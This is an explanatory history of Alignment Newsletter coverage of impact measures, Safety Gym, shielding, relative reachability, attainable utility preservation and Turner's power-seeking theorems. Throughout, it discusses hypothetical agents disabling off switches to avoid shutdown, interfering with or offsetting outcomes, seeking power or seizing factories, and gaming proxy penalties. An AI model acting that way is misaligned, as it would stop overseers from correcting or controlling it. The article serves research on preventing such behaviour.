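# How the Alignment Newsletter covered impact measures and side-effect research, 2018 to 2020

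## The newsletter and the problems of side effects, exploration and shutdown

An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an AI agent from disrupting its surroundings in ways its stated goal does not mention. Most of the main proposals appeared between 2018 and 2020, and the Alignment Newsletter summarized them as they came out. The newsletter was a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, founded it and wrote most of it.

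The newsletter began as weekly emails that Shah wrote for his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. They found the emails useful, so he made them public. Shah's index, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), lists 173 numbered issues, known as AN #1 and so on, the first dated 9 April 2018. The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version recorded by Robert Miles, lists the last issue under 21 July 2022. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), eight people were writing summaries by September 2019 and could choose to be paid.

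Shah counted 889 subscribers on 5 April 2019, which puzzled him because he estimated that the field had at most 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers. The newsletter had over 2,400 subscribers in April 2021 and over 2,600 in May 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

Each summary is credited to its writer, and a separately marked opinion often follows. Shah explained in a later issue that a summary contains things the work's authors would agree with, while an opinion contains what he himself believes. He usually left out of a summary any claim he thought wrong, unless it was central to the work, so an omission may reflect a disagreement. He often let authors comment on both parts. One reader remarked in 2019 that he avoided strong negative opinions, which is a reason to take his milder reservations seriously. Shah also said that year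 that his views were growing more stable, mainly because he had started the newsletter while still new to the field. He wrote his first opinions on impact measures during that early period.

Shah sorted the items under subject headings, one of which, "Preventing bad behavior", included work on side effects. All the summaries also went into a public spreadsheet, with columns for category, authors, year, issue, summary and opinion. Shah once told readers to think of the spreadsheet as the real product and the weekly email as its changelog. However, some rows give a work's title, authors and issue but no summary or opinion.

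Shah had ties to several of the people whose work he judged. He co-wrote a paper on agents' tendency to seek power with Alex Turner, one of the two main designers of impact measures. He was also the first author of a 2019 paper on a different way to avoid side effects, in which the agent infers people's preferences from the initial state of their environment. In autumn 2020 he left CHAI for DeepMind, where Victoria Krakovna, the other main designer, worked. He announced the move at the start of AN #122 (October 2020) and wrote that readers who had been taking his summaries of CHAI's work with a grain of salt should now do the same with his summaries of DeepMind's. He said he tried not to be biased, "but who knows how well I succeed at that". The same issue contains a favorable opinion of a new paper by Krakovna and colleagues. Despite these ties, he still published his doubts about impact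 measures.

### What a reward leaves out

Most of this research assumes reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. The method suits problems where behavior is easier to score than to produce. For example, a designer can score walking by the distance covered without knowing how to specify the movements.

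The agent has only the score to guide it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses the standard example of a robot that earns reward for moving quickly across a room, with a vase on the shortest path. The robot could go around, but it breaks the vase because the vase is not part of its objective. A side effect, in this sense, is a disruption of the environment that the task does not require.

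Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI, made the point more generally. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, a system that optimizes it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Whenever changing an unmentioned variable improves the objective even slightly, nothing in the objective counts against the change, so a strong optimizer will keep making it. The vase is a mild case, since the robot saves only a few steps by breaking it, but a more capable agent can change more variables.

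*Alignment Newsletter* #76 (December 2019) summarizes a post by Krakovna and colleagues that classifies specification problems using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimize for it. Designers choose a proxy for what they want, and the proxy leads to good behavior in the training environments. In new conditions, the agent may then find an extreme state where the proxy no longer matches the designers' aim. Shah's summary places most of the classic worries about objectives, including negative side effects, in this category.

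Safe exploration is a different problem from avoiding side effects, though both can involve a broken vase. Klassen and colleagues distinguish the two by when the harm occurs: side effects come from a fully trained policy, while safe exploration concerns harm during training. A trained robot that drives through a vase because its reward permits it has a side-effect problem. A robot that breaks a dozen vases while learning that its designers penalize breakage has an exploration problem, even if it never touches a vase again.

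An agent is interruptible if its operators can stop it and it does not resist being stopped or try to get itself stopped. Reinforcement learning does not produce such agents by default. A stopped agent collects no further reward, so an agent that understands its off switch has a reason to keep operators from using it. If a designer tries to fix this by rewarding the agent for being stopped, the agent has a reason to provoke a stop. Impact penalties are also relevant to this problem, because a shutdown changes what the agent can do afterwards.

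The newsletter gave safe exploration little space and interruptibility even less. Shah's index lists 120 issues with descriptive titles, which began with AN #54 in spring 2019. Two of those titles mention safe exploration, and none mentions interruptibility or shutdown. The database also has scattered entries on these topics. AN #57 (June 2019) covers a theoretical paper on worlds that contain traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot recover from. An agent exploring such a world alone has no performance guarantee, because a single step into a trap permanently reduces its reward. The paper gives the agent an advisor who always avoids traps and has at least a small probability of acting optimally. It proves that, under these assumptions, an algorithm exists whose average loss per step, compared with the best policy, approaches zero.

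An entry in AN #22 (September 2018) covers corrigibility, which is related to shutdown but broader than interruptibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction from people, including being switched off. Stuart Armstrong had argued that an AI system could face situations in which every available action affects human values. If none of those actions is corrigible, he noted, it is unclear how a superintelligent corrigible system could do anything at all. Shah summarized the post in a few lines and gave no opinion.

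### Counting violations: AN #76

The first of the two titled issues covers Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released on 21 November 2019. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that safe exploration will become a bigger problem. Most successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators, where a crash does no harm. They expected training to move into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate, and they wanted a common test before that happened. Researchers had been using different environments and scores, which made methods hard to compare.

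Safety Gym has 18 benchmark environments, plus 9 simpler ones for checking task performance separately from safety. The agent controls one of three simulated robots, which has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box to a target, and it incurs a cost when the robot hits an obstacle. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

The environments keep reward and cost apart. The framework is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent looks for the policy π that solves

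maximize J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here J_r(π) is the policy's average reward, J_c(π) is its average cost, and d is a limit that a person sets. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

The more obvious approach is to subtract the cost from the reward as a penalty, but Ray and colleagues object to this for two reasons. First, the designer has to choose the size of the penalty without being able to check in advance which size produces the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't address safety during training, even where the final policy is safe. The first objection also applies to impact measures, because they are penalties whose weight somebody has to choose.

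The benchmark compares ordinary algorithms, which ignore the cost, with two kinds of constrained algorithm. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep each update within the limit, and it recalculates its penalty coefficient from scratch each time. The Lagrangian methods maximize the reward minus an adaptive factor times the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO did worse. According to AN #76, the Lagrangian methods incurred far less cost during training and kept to the limits more reliably afterwards, though they also earned less reward. On some tasks, no algorithm earned more than trivial reward while staying within the limits.

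The newsletter printed two opinions. The summarizer, who signs as Flo, was "quite excited" and expected ready-made environments and OpenAI's prestige to draw more machine learning researchers to the subject. But Flo saw a risk that constraints merely shift the problem of correct specification from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues respond to this objection in their paper by arguing that agents can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. They add that a cost function such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. This second claim is plausible for rules of this kind, but they offer it as a conjecture.

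Shah argues that the framework itself has a limit. An untrained policy has no information about the constraints and has to violate them to discover them, so the number of violations can never fall to zero without another source of information, typically an overseer. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Safety Gym* (2019), which raises the prospect of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An agent that learns only from its own costs cannot do that. Ray and colleagues' scoring allows for violations during training. It records the average cost over the whole of training, alongside the final policy's reward and constraint satisfaction, so a lower average counts as progress even if it is above zero.

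Shah also doubted how much the problem mattered in the long term. He usually worried more about an AI system that plots against people because its goals differ from theirs than about one that has not yet learned what people object to.

### Shielding: AN #124

Eleven months later the newsletter highlighted a method that does reach zero violations, by supplying the missing information in advance. It uses a shield, a filter between the agent and its environment that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The usual approach is to compute a single shield for every state the agent could be in before training starts. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) instead compute a shield for the agent's current policy. A policy visits only a small part of the possible states, so its shield is easier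 to compute and can permit more actions.

Their system, Revel, starts with a worst-case model of the environment, which lists every state that might follow from a given action in a given state. It also needs a simple safe policy g, which a person has to write by hand. As *Alignment Newsletter* #124 (November 2020) explains, g has to be simple enough for verification software to find what the paper calls an inductive safety invariant, which is a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that g can never leave, even in the worst case.

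Training then runs in a loop:

1. A neural network f learns to imitate g. This takes only runs of g, which is known to be safe.
2. The agent acts on a combined policy h. In each state it takes the action f proposes if every possible result lies inside the invariant, and otherwise it takes g's action. Either way it stays inside.
3. The system uses the data from h to improve f. Since g and the invariant have not changed, the improved h is as safe as the old one.
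4. The system converts h back into a simple policy, finds a new invariant for it, and starts again.

In simple continuous-control tasks, Revel learned policies that earned high reward and never violated safety. It also explored safely in many scenarios where CPO, the weaker performer in Safety Gym, did not.

Shah liked the paper, and said this was partly because he had once worked in programming languages, a field that includes formal verification. His main argument was that machine learning scales well partly because it can ignore the vast majority of possible inputs, and that a shield loses this advantage because it has to be correct everywhere. His one technical complaint was that step 3 updates f as though f had chosen all the actions, when g chose some of them. This seemed to him to introduce a bias that a different learning algorithm would have avoided.

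AN #124 describes two related papers under its "Verification" heading. In the older one, He Zhu and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation, so their shield protects only the finished policy. This is not safe exploration by the definitions above. Nathan Hunt and colleagues study agents that see only pixels. They write an abstract model of the environment by hand, build the shield on that model, and use an object detector to translate each image into the model's terms. Exploration stays safe as long as the detector makes few errors.

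Each guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales better than earlier work, but its strict guarantees still require the dynamics relevant to safety to be known. Someone also has to specify which states are unsafe. Shah called such fuzzy specifications the real challenge for formal verification in alignment, and suggested that human feedback might gradually widen a whitelist of permitted states, so that nobody would have to define safety completely at the start. Neither a shield nor Safety Gym's costs would protect a vase that nobody thought to list, which is the kind of protection Krakovna and Turner wanted from a penalty.

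## Krakovna and Turner: preserve what the agent could still reach or achieve

In June 2018 Krakovna proposed a penalty that does not need a list of fragile objects. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, treats breaking the vase as a side effect, but not breaking eggs when a cooking robot has to do so to make an omelette.

Krakovna criticized two existing approaches. Some researchers rewarded agents for keeping their starting state reachable. This gives an agent a reason to prevent every irreversible event, including a person eating a meal. And once its task has required one irreversible step, the agent loses no more reward by doing further damage. Other researchers penalized distance from the default outcome, meaning what would have happened without the agent. Distance is the same in both directions, so the agent is penalized as much for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one.

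Relative reachability takes the comparison with the default outcome from the distance penalty and the concern with reachability from the other approach. It then asks about every state, so that each further loss adds to the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

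where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state that the agent can reach quickly scores close to 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. If γ is exactly 1, time does not matter and R is simply the chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

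d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and the baseline is the state against which the agent's effects are measured. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times d. With a suitable β, the large reward for making an omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from taking a shortcut is less than the penalty for breaking the vase.

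As an invented example, suppose a world has ten states, γ is 1, and all ten states stay reachable if the agent does nothing. The agent breaks a vase, and the five states that contain an intact vase become unreachable. The penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. If the agent then breaks something else and makes two more states unreachable, the penalty rises to 0.7. A penalty for making the baseline unreachable would have reached its maximum when the vase broke and stayed there.

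*Alignment Newsletter* #10 (June 2018) highlighted the paper. Shah thought the solution worked well in theory compared with other proposals. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet practical, because the agent has to know every state, compute reachability between every pair of states, and simulate what would have happened without the agent. Shah also thought a formula for common sense would very likely be misspecified, but that it might work well combined with learning from human data.

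### Attainable utility

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was working on the same problem. In the summer of 2018, in his post *Worrying about the Vase*, he proposed whitelisting, which allows an agent to make only the kinds of change on an approved list. On 2 September, according to the index of his website, TurnTrout, he published a list of properties an impact measure should have. He later wrote, in a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), that he no longer supported using that list as a guide.

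Turner's main proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), followed on 18 September. It defines impact as change in the agent's ability to achieve goals. According to AN #25 (September 2018), the first version considered every computable utility function and weighted each by 2 to the power of minus the length of its description, so that simple goals counted most. The designer would pick one reference action, measure its impact, and limit the agent's total impact to at most N times that amount.

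No real agent can consider every computable goal. In December 2018 Turner announced a simpler version in *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, and AN #39 (January 2019) is the issue that the newsletter later cited for AUP. This version uses a finite set of n auxiliary rewards, goals that the agent is not asked to pursue. For each one the agent learns a Q-value. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best for that goal. In its plainest form, the penalized reward is

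R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum measures how far the action moves the agent's abilities, up or down, compared with waiting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) divides the sum by the total of the inaction Q-values instead of n, so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel out. When an agent ends an episode by reaching its goal, every auxiliary Q-value falls to zero, so the divided penalty is exactly 1. An agent that earns 1 for the goal is left with 1 − λ, so it will never finish if λ is above 1.

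Their argument for AUP starts from how people specify rewards in practice. Designers supply a reward, watch what happens and correct it. A correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked the equipment needed for the corrected task. The designers cannot say in advance what the right reward is, but damage tends to affect many goals at once. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal is not among them.

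Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random in their experiments, and five were enough to prevent the side effects. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. But the worlds were tiny, and each random reward assigned a value to every possible state, so losing access to any state was likely to affect how well the agent could do on at least one reward. For environments that the agent sees only in part, they suggested a small set of rewards somewhat relevant to the task.

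The designer still has to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) automates this step by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also lets the designer replace the Q-values with any scoring functions.

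### The exchange about shutdown

Shah called AUP "quite a big improvement" in AN #25, though he doubted that an agent under such a penalty could do anything useful. He also credited AUP with handling shutdown, which relative reachability did not. AUP heavily penalizes actions that change the probability of shutdown because they greatly change what the agent can achieve afterwards.

Krakovna replied that this feature came from the choice to penalize any change rather than only decreases, which is separate from the choice of measure. Relative reachability ignores increases by default. She expected it to handle shutdown too if it counted increases, and expected AUP to fail if it ignored them.

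The ten-state world shows why. Suppose the operators are about to switch the agent off, which would leave only the switched-off state reachable. The agent blocks the switch, so all ten states stay reachable. A penalty on decreases is 0, because no state is harder to reach than it would have been by default, but a penalty on absolute change is 0.9, because nine of the ten states would otherwise have become unreachable.

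Shah agreed, saying he had cut a lot from the summary to keep it short and wished he had linked to an earlier comment in which Krakovna separated these design choices. His summary had also argued that AUP and relative reachability penalized the same thing in the test worlds, because an agent there can never increase the number of states it can reach, but this argument fails whenever the default is shutdown.

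Krakovna pointed out that penalizing increases would break an asymmetry that relative reachability was meant to have. An agent that rescues a vase leaves more states reachable than the default would, so an absolute penalty would penalize the rescue. It would also treat removing an off switch the same as removing an ordinary obstacle, since both increase what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because they wanted designers to remain able to correct the agent. Their penalty also doesn't encourage the agent to switch itself off, since waiting is never penalized.

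### Baselines, interference and offsetting

AN #49 (March 2019) describes both lines of work in terms of the same three choices: the baseline, the measure for comparing states, and whether to penalize decreases or all changes. Shah wrote that he had watched this unification take shape for about half a year and was glad to see it explained clearly. He especially emphasized Turner's idea that penalizing increases discourages an agent from acquiring abilities that would serve almost any goal, and noted that academic papers usually omitted this idea.

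The simplest baseline is the starting state. Under this baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for everything that changes, including apples growing on trees, so it has a reason to stop those changes. Krakovna calls this interference. In her standard example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. But this inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which Krakovna calls offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Its best strategy is to collect the reward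 and then put the vase back on the belt.

At each step, Turner's stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's action with doing nothing from that step onward. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so putting it back would only add another penalty.

Resetting the baseline at each step can hide delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. To catch this, both research groups used inaction rollouts. They simulate the agent doing nothing for some time after the action, and for the same time without the action, then compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

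The stepwise baseline also bears on an objection Shah raised in AN #10, before that baseline existed. He imagined an agent that fells some trees to build a house. Without their shade a shallow pond evaporates, and the wind picks up and brings down more leaves. None of this would happen if the agent did nothing, so the agent is penalized for all of it at every step. More generally, the longer an agent acts, the further it gets from the inaction baseline and the less useful the comparison becomes.

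The stepwise baseline addresses most of this. Once the trees are down, the pond dries out whether or not the agent lays the next brick, so the drying adds nothing to the penalty for laying it. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the drying when it fells the trees, which seems right, since the felling caused it. After that, however, it has no reason to refill the pond.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash. The agent can therefore spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a default such as following the road, but they admit that one is hard to define without reference to the task. In a talk, Krakovna (2019) listed how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question.

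### What the gridworlds showed

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had set the pattern of giving each world a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what the designer really wants.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on the hidden score for causing the side effect. In the off-switch world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best it could do was accept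 shutdown and fail the task. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Turner and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise baseline, absolute change) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
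| AUP penalizing decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, decreases only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

AUP passed all five worlds and relative reachability failed two, but this is not evidence that attainable utility is the better measure. Relative reachability failed on the vase, and so did AUP when it used the same baseline. Relative reachability also failed on the off switch, and so did AUP when it ignored increases. Turner and colleagues concluded that AUP's advantage came from its baseline and from counting increases, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds if it did the same.

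The version without a model failed for a different reason. It can compare an action only with waiting for a single step. After that step, the agent can still disable the switch, so waiting barely reduces its ability to stay on. With the discount factor they used, 0.996, and staying on as the only auxiliary reward, the undivided penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

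For the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues ran their own comparison, combining the three baselines with three measures: unreachability of the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages of 20 runs. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to interfere with the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. One exception was relative reachability with γ set to 1, penalizing only decreases in reachability. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off incurs no penalty and leaves nothing to offset. In a world with a box to push, unreachability failed under every baseline. Moving the box at all brought the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shortest path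 and pushed the box into a corner.

Their off-switch test confirmed Krakovna's reply to Shah. With the inaction baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when penalized only for decreases, but left it alone when penalized for any change. The result depends on how the environment represents interruption, and it did not hold in a different gridworld where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

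Krakovna's post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* notes that the two groups wrote separate code and got similar results. The results differed only for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world, where Turner's agent disabled the switch and Krakovna's did not. This agreement is good evidence for the link between each design choice and each bad incentive. It is weaker evidence that a designer could use these penalties, because Krakovna and colleagues picked β for each penalty by looking at the hidden score, which is available only in tests. The agents in these experiments also choose their actions by calculating expected reward. Turner later added a warning to the TurnTrout copy of the December 2018 post, calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals.

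### Future tasks and the case for some offsetting

Krakovna returned to the problem in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which derives the penalty from a reason for caring about side effects. People may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, so the method gives the agent an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. If the agent would need n steps to reach the state, the task is worth γ^n. Breaking a vase reduces the extra reward because the agent can no longer complete any task that needs the vase.

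On its own, this reward encourages interference, since an agent that takes the sushi keeps sushi tasks possible. The paper gives the first formal definition of an interference incentive. The incentive exists if any policy does better than the default policy when the task reward is set to zero and only the extra reward remains.

To remove it, the method imagines a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents set off for the goal state, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. If the reference agent needs n′ steps, the task is worth γ^max(n, n′). When the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent never arrives, and the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish. For a world without chance events, Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy then beats the default. They also show that the incentives match those of relative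 reachability, because

γ^max(n, n′) = γ^n′ − max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0).

The last term is the loss of reachability for that state, and the agent cannot affect γ^n′.

The proof does not apply when chance plays a part. For example, a person might walk into the room and knock over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the others. To do both, it would have to compare its effects with what would otherwise have happened on that particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to make that comparison outside a simulator.

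The reference agent has been idle from the beginning, so the method returns to the inaction baseline, which brings back offsetting. AN #122 reports their defense that offsetting is often what people want. For example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. With the inaction baseline, the vase is still standing in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

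The agent should close the door, which is not part of the task, but it should not offset the task itself by putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward for this distinction. They say the designer should reward the agent for every state in which the vase is off the belt, not for the act of taking it off. They consider this a fair demand because the designer has to specify only what the agent should do, not everything it should avoid. A designer can still leave something off this shorter list. Returning to the inaction baseline also revives Shah's objection from AN #10. The house-building agent once again has a reason to refill the pond, but it also keeps losing reward for every later consequence of the felled trees that it cannot reverse.

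Shah liked the "somewhat more principled underpinning" and found it encouraging that the new formalization gave results similar to the earlier ones. He had commented on drafts of the paper. In the gridworlds, an agent using the exact version of the method did not interfere with the sushi and caused no side effects in the worlds with a vase, a box, or two boxes and two coins. A reward for keeping the starting state reachable protected only the vase. This time the researchers set β without the hidden score, using the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. The exact version ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins, but a small neural network that estimated the future-task values could handle that world. The agent using it averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

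## Turner's later case: penalize gains in power

When Turner wrote his first paper on AUP, he could not explain formally why an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals should also protect the goals people care about. He told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that the lack of a formal explanation led him to study power. Turner uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He gave his informal explanation in *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of 15 posts in three parts that he published as TurnTrout (2019).

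### From impact to catastrophe

Turner's argument starts from the claim that an event matters to someone when it changes their ability to get what they want. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late but little to anyone else.

People judge their prospects by what they believe, so an event affects them when it changes those beliefs. Someone who heard last week that their flight was cancelled isn't affected again when the departure board confirms it. The size of a physical change is a poor guide to its effect on people. If an AI system rearranged stars that nobody could ever reach, it would change the state of the world enormously but hardly affect people's plans. Turner thought earlier researchers were wrong to define impact in terms of the world's state.

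Turner relied mostly on introspection for evidence, asking readers to imagine various events and compare their reactions. *Alignment Newsletter* #68 (October 2019) made this part of the sequence its title item, and Shah warned readers that his summary would spoil the exercises.

Some events help or hurt almost everyone. An asteroid that destroyed the Earth would ruin both a plan to make paperclips and a plan to help humanity flourish. Money, knowledge and a perfectly loyal army are useful for most goals. When several agents share a world, one agent's gain can be another's loss, because resources one seizes are no longer available to the rest.

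From this Turner drew the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that when a goal is unaligned, meaning it doesn't match what people want, the best possible way to pursue it (its optimal policy) tends to cause a catastrophe because the agent has a reason to seek power. Under this conjecture, if a system with the goal of making paperclips causes a catastrophe, it does so because controlling more of the world, including the parts people depend on, helps it make paperclips, not because it is hostile to people.

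An agent with no incentive to gain power would then lack the usual motive for catastrophe. In the conceptual version of AUP, Turner imagined an agent that receives its task reward minus a penalty for changing its power, with "power" understood intuitively rather than defined by a formula. A paperclip-making agent of this kind would not build lots of factories or copy itself, but it could make an existing process somewhat more efficient. It would only have to consider its own abilities, rather than trace its effects through the whole world.

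Turner supports some steps better than others. He argues for his definition of impact and for the claim that some events affect nearly every goal, and both are easy to accept. The link from unaligned goals to catastrophe is a conjecture, and in *Alignment Newsletter* #91 (March 2020), Shah called the argument for it intuitive but "certainly not ironclad". The last step follows logically, but the conjecture is only about what unaligned goals "tend to" do, and the inference doesn't cover goals that directly call for harm.

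Turner's method of lowering the penalty until the agent becomes useful is safe only under the further practical assumption that catastrophes require much more power than useful work does, for example ten times as much.

Shah called the conceptual part his favorite in the sequence. He believed researchers should mainly try to stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe intentionally, rather than try to guarantee that it never makes an accidental mistake. He saw the conjecture as one way to make that aim precise. He also thought it was a clearer version of the older idea that the risk comes from subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal.

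### What the theorems on power prove

The formal work deals with one part of this argument, the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. *Alignment Newsletter* #78 (December 2019) explains the definitions. Suppose that an observer does not know an agent's goal and assigns a probability to each possible goal R. Apart from some technical adjustments, the power of a state s is

Power(s) = E[V_R(s)],

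where V_R(s) is the attainable utility of goal R from state s, and E is the average over the possible goals. An action is instrumentally convergent to the extent that it is likely to be optimal, given the observer's uncertainty. The agent itself knows its goal and pursues it perfectly.

Optimal agents do not necessarily tend to move to states with more power. Shah's counterexample is a school leaver choosing between college and a gap year. Suppose that 98% of careers require college. After a gap year, the student can still go to college or pursue one of the other careers, so the gap year gives a patient student more power. But a student who already knows which career they want will go straight to college 98% of the time.

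Turner at first overstated his result. AN #78 listed his post under a title that described seeking power as "provably" instrumentally convergent. In a follow-up, he acknowledged that Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found a subtle problem with his interpretation of the theorem, and the title in the sequence now uses "often" instead of "provably".

AN #78 does report one result as proved, for worlds where every action leads to a new state until the agent reaches a final state and stays there. If many states offer a choice of actions, an agent that gives enough weight to the distant future is more likely to take a long route to its final state than a short one. Shah illustrates this with tic-tac-toe against an opponent who plays perfectly. An agent that receives a random reward for each board position, rather than a reward for winning, will probably play until the board is full. The number of positions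 it can reach grows exponentially with the length of the game, so the best one is likely to come late.

Shah liked the definitions but noted that real goals do not come from a simple random draw and that real environments have more structure. Powerful AI systems also will not be perfectly optimal or know everything about their environment in advance. He still thought results for particular cases could provide useful intuition.

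Turner, Smith and colleagues, including Shah, later extended the theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), which proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments for AI risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but that the claim may not predict much, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the kind that most concerned Turner.

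Even where the theorems apply, they cover only the agent's own options. They do not prove that the agent would take options away from people, or that the result would be catastrophic. That part of the conjecture still depends on the informal argument about shared resources.

### From the concept to a formula

Shah thought it reasonable to aim for AI systems that do not seek power, and said this could plausibly become an important part of alignment. But in AN #91 he objected to how AUP puts that aim into practice.

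In Turner's theory, an event has an impact on an agent when it changes the agent's beliefs about what it can achieve. AUP is supposed to work even for an optimal agent with the wrong goal. In a deterministic world, such an agent knows from the start what it will do and what will follow. If it plans to take over a country's factories, its estimate of what it can achieve already assumes it will control them. The takeover does not change that estimate, so by Turner's definition it has no impact on the agent.

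A working penalty therefore has to measure something else. The designer could calculate power from beliefs less informed than the agent's own, but then the penalty wouldn't use what the agent understands about the world. The original AUP formula instead uses a proxy for power, the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary rewards, but a capable agent can game such proxies.

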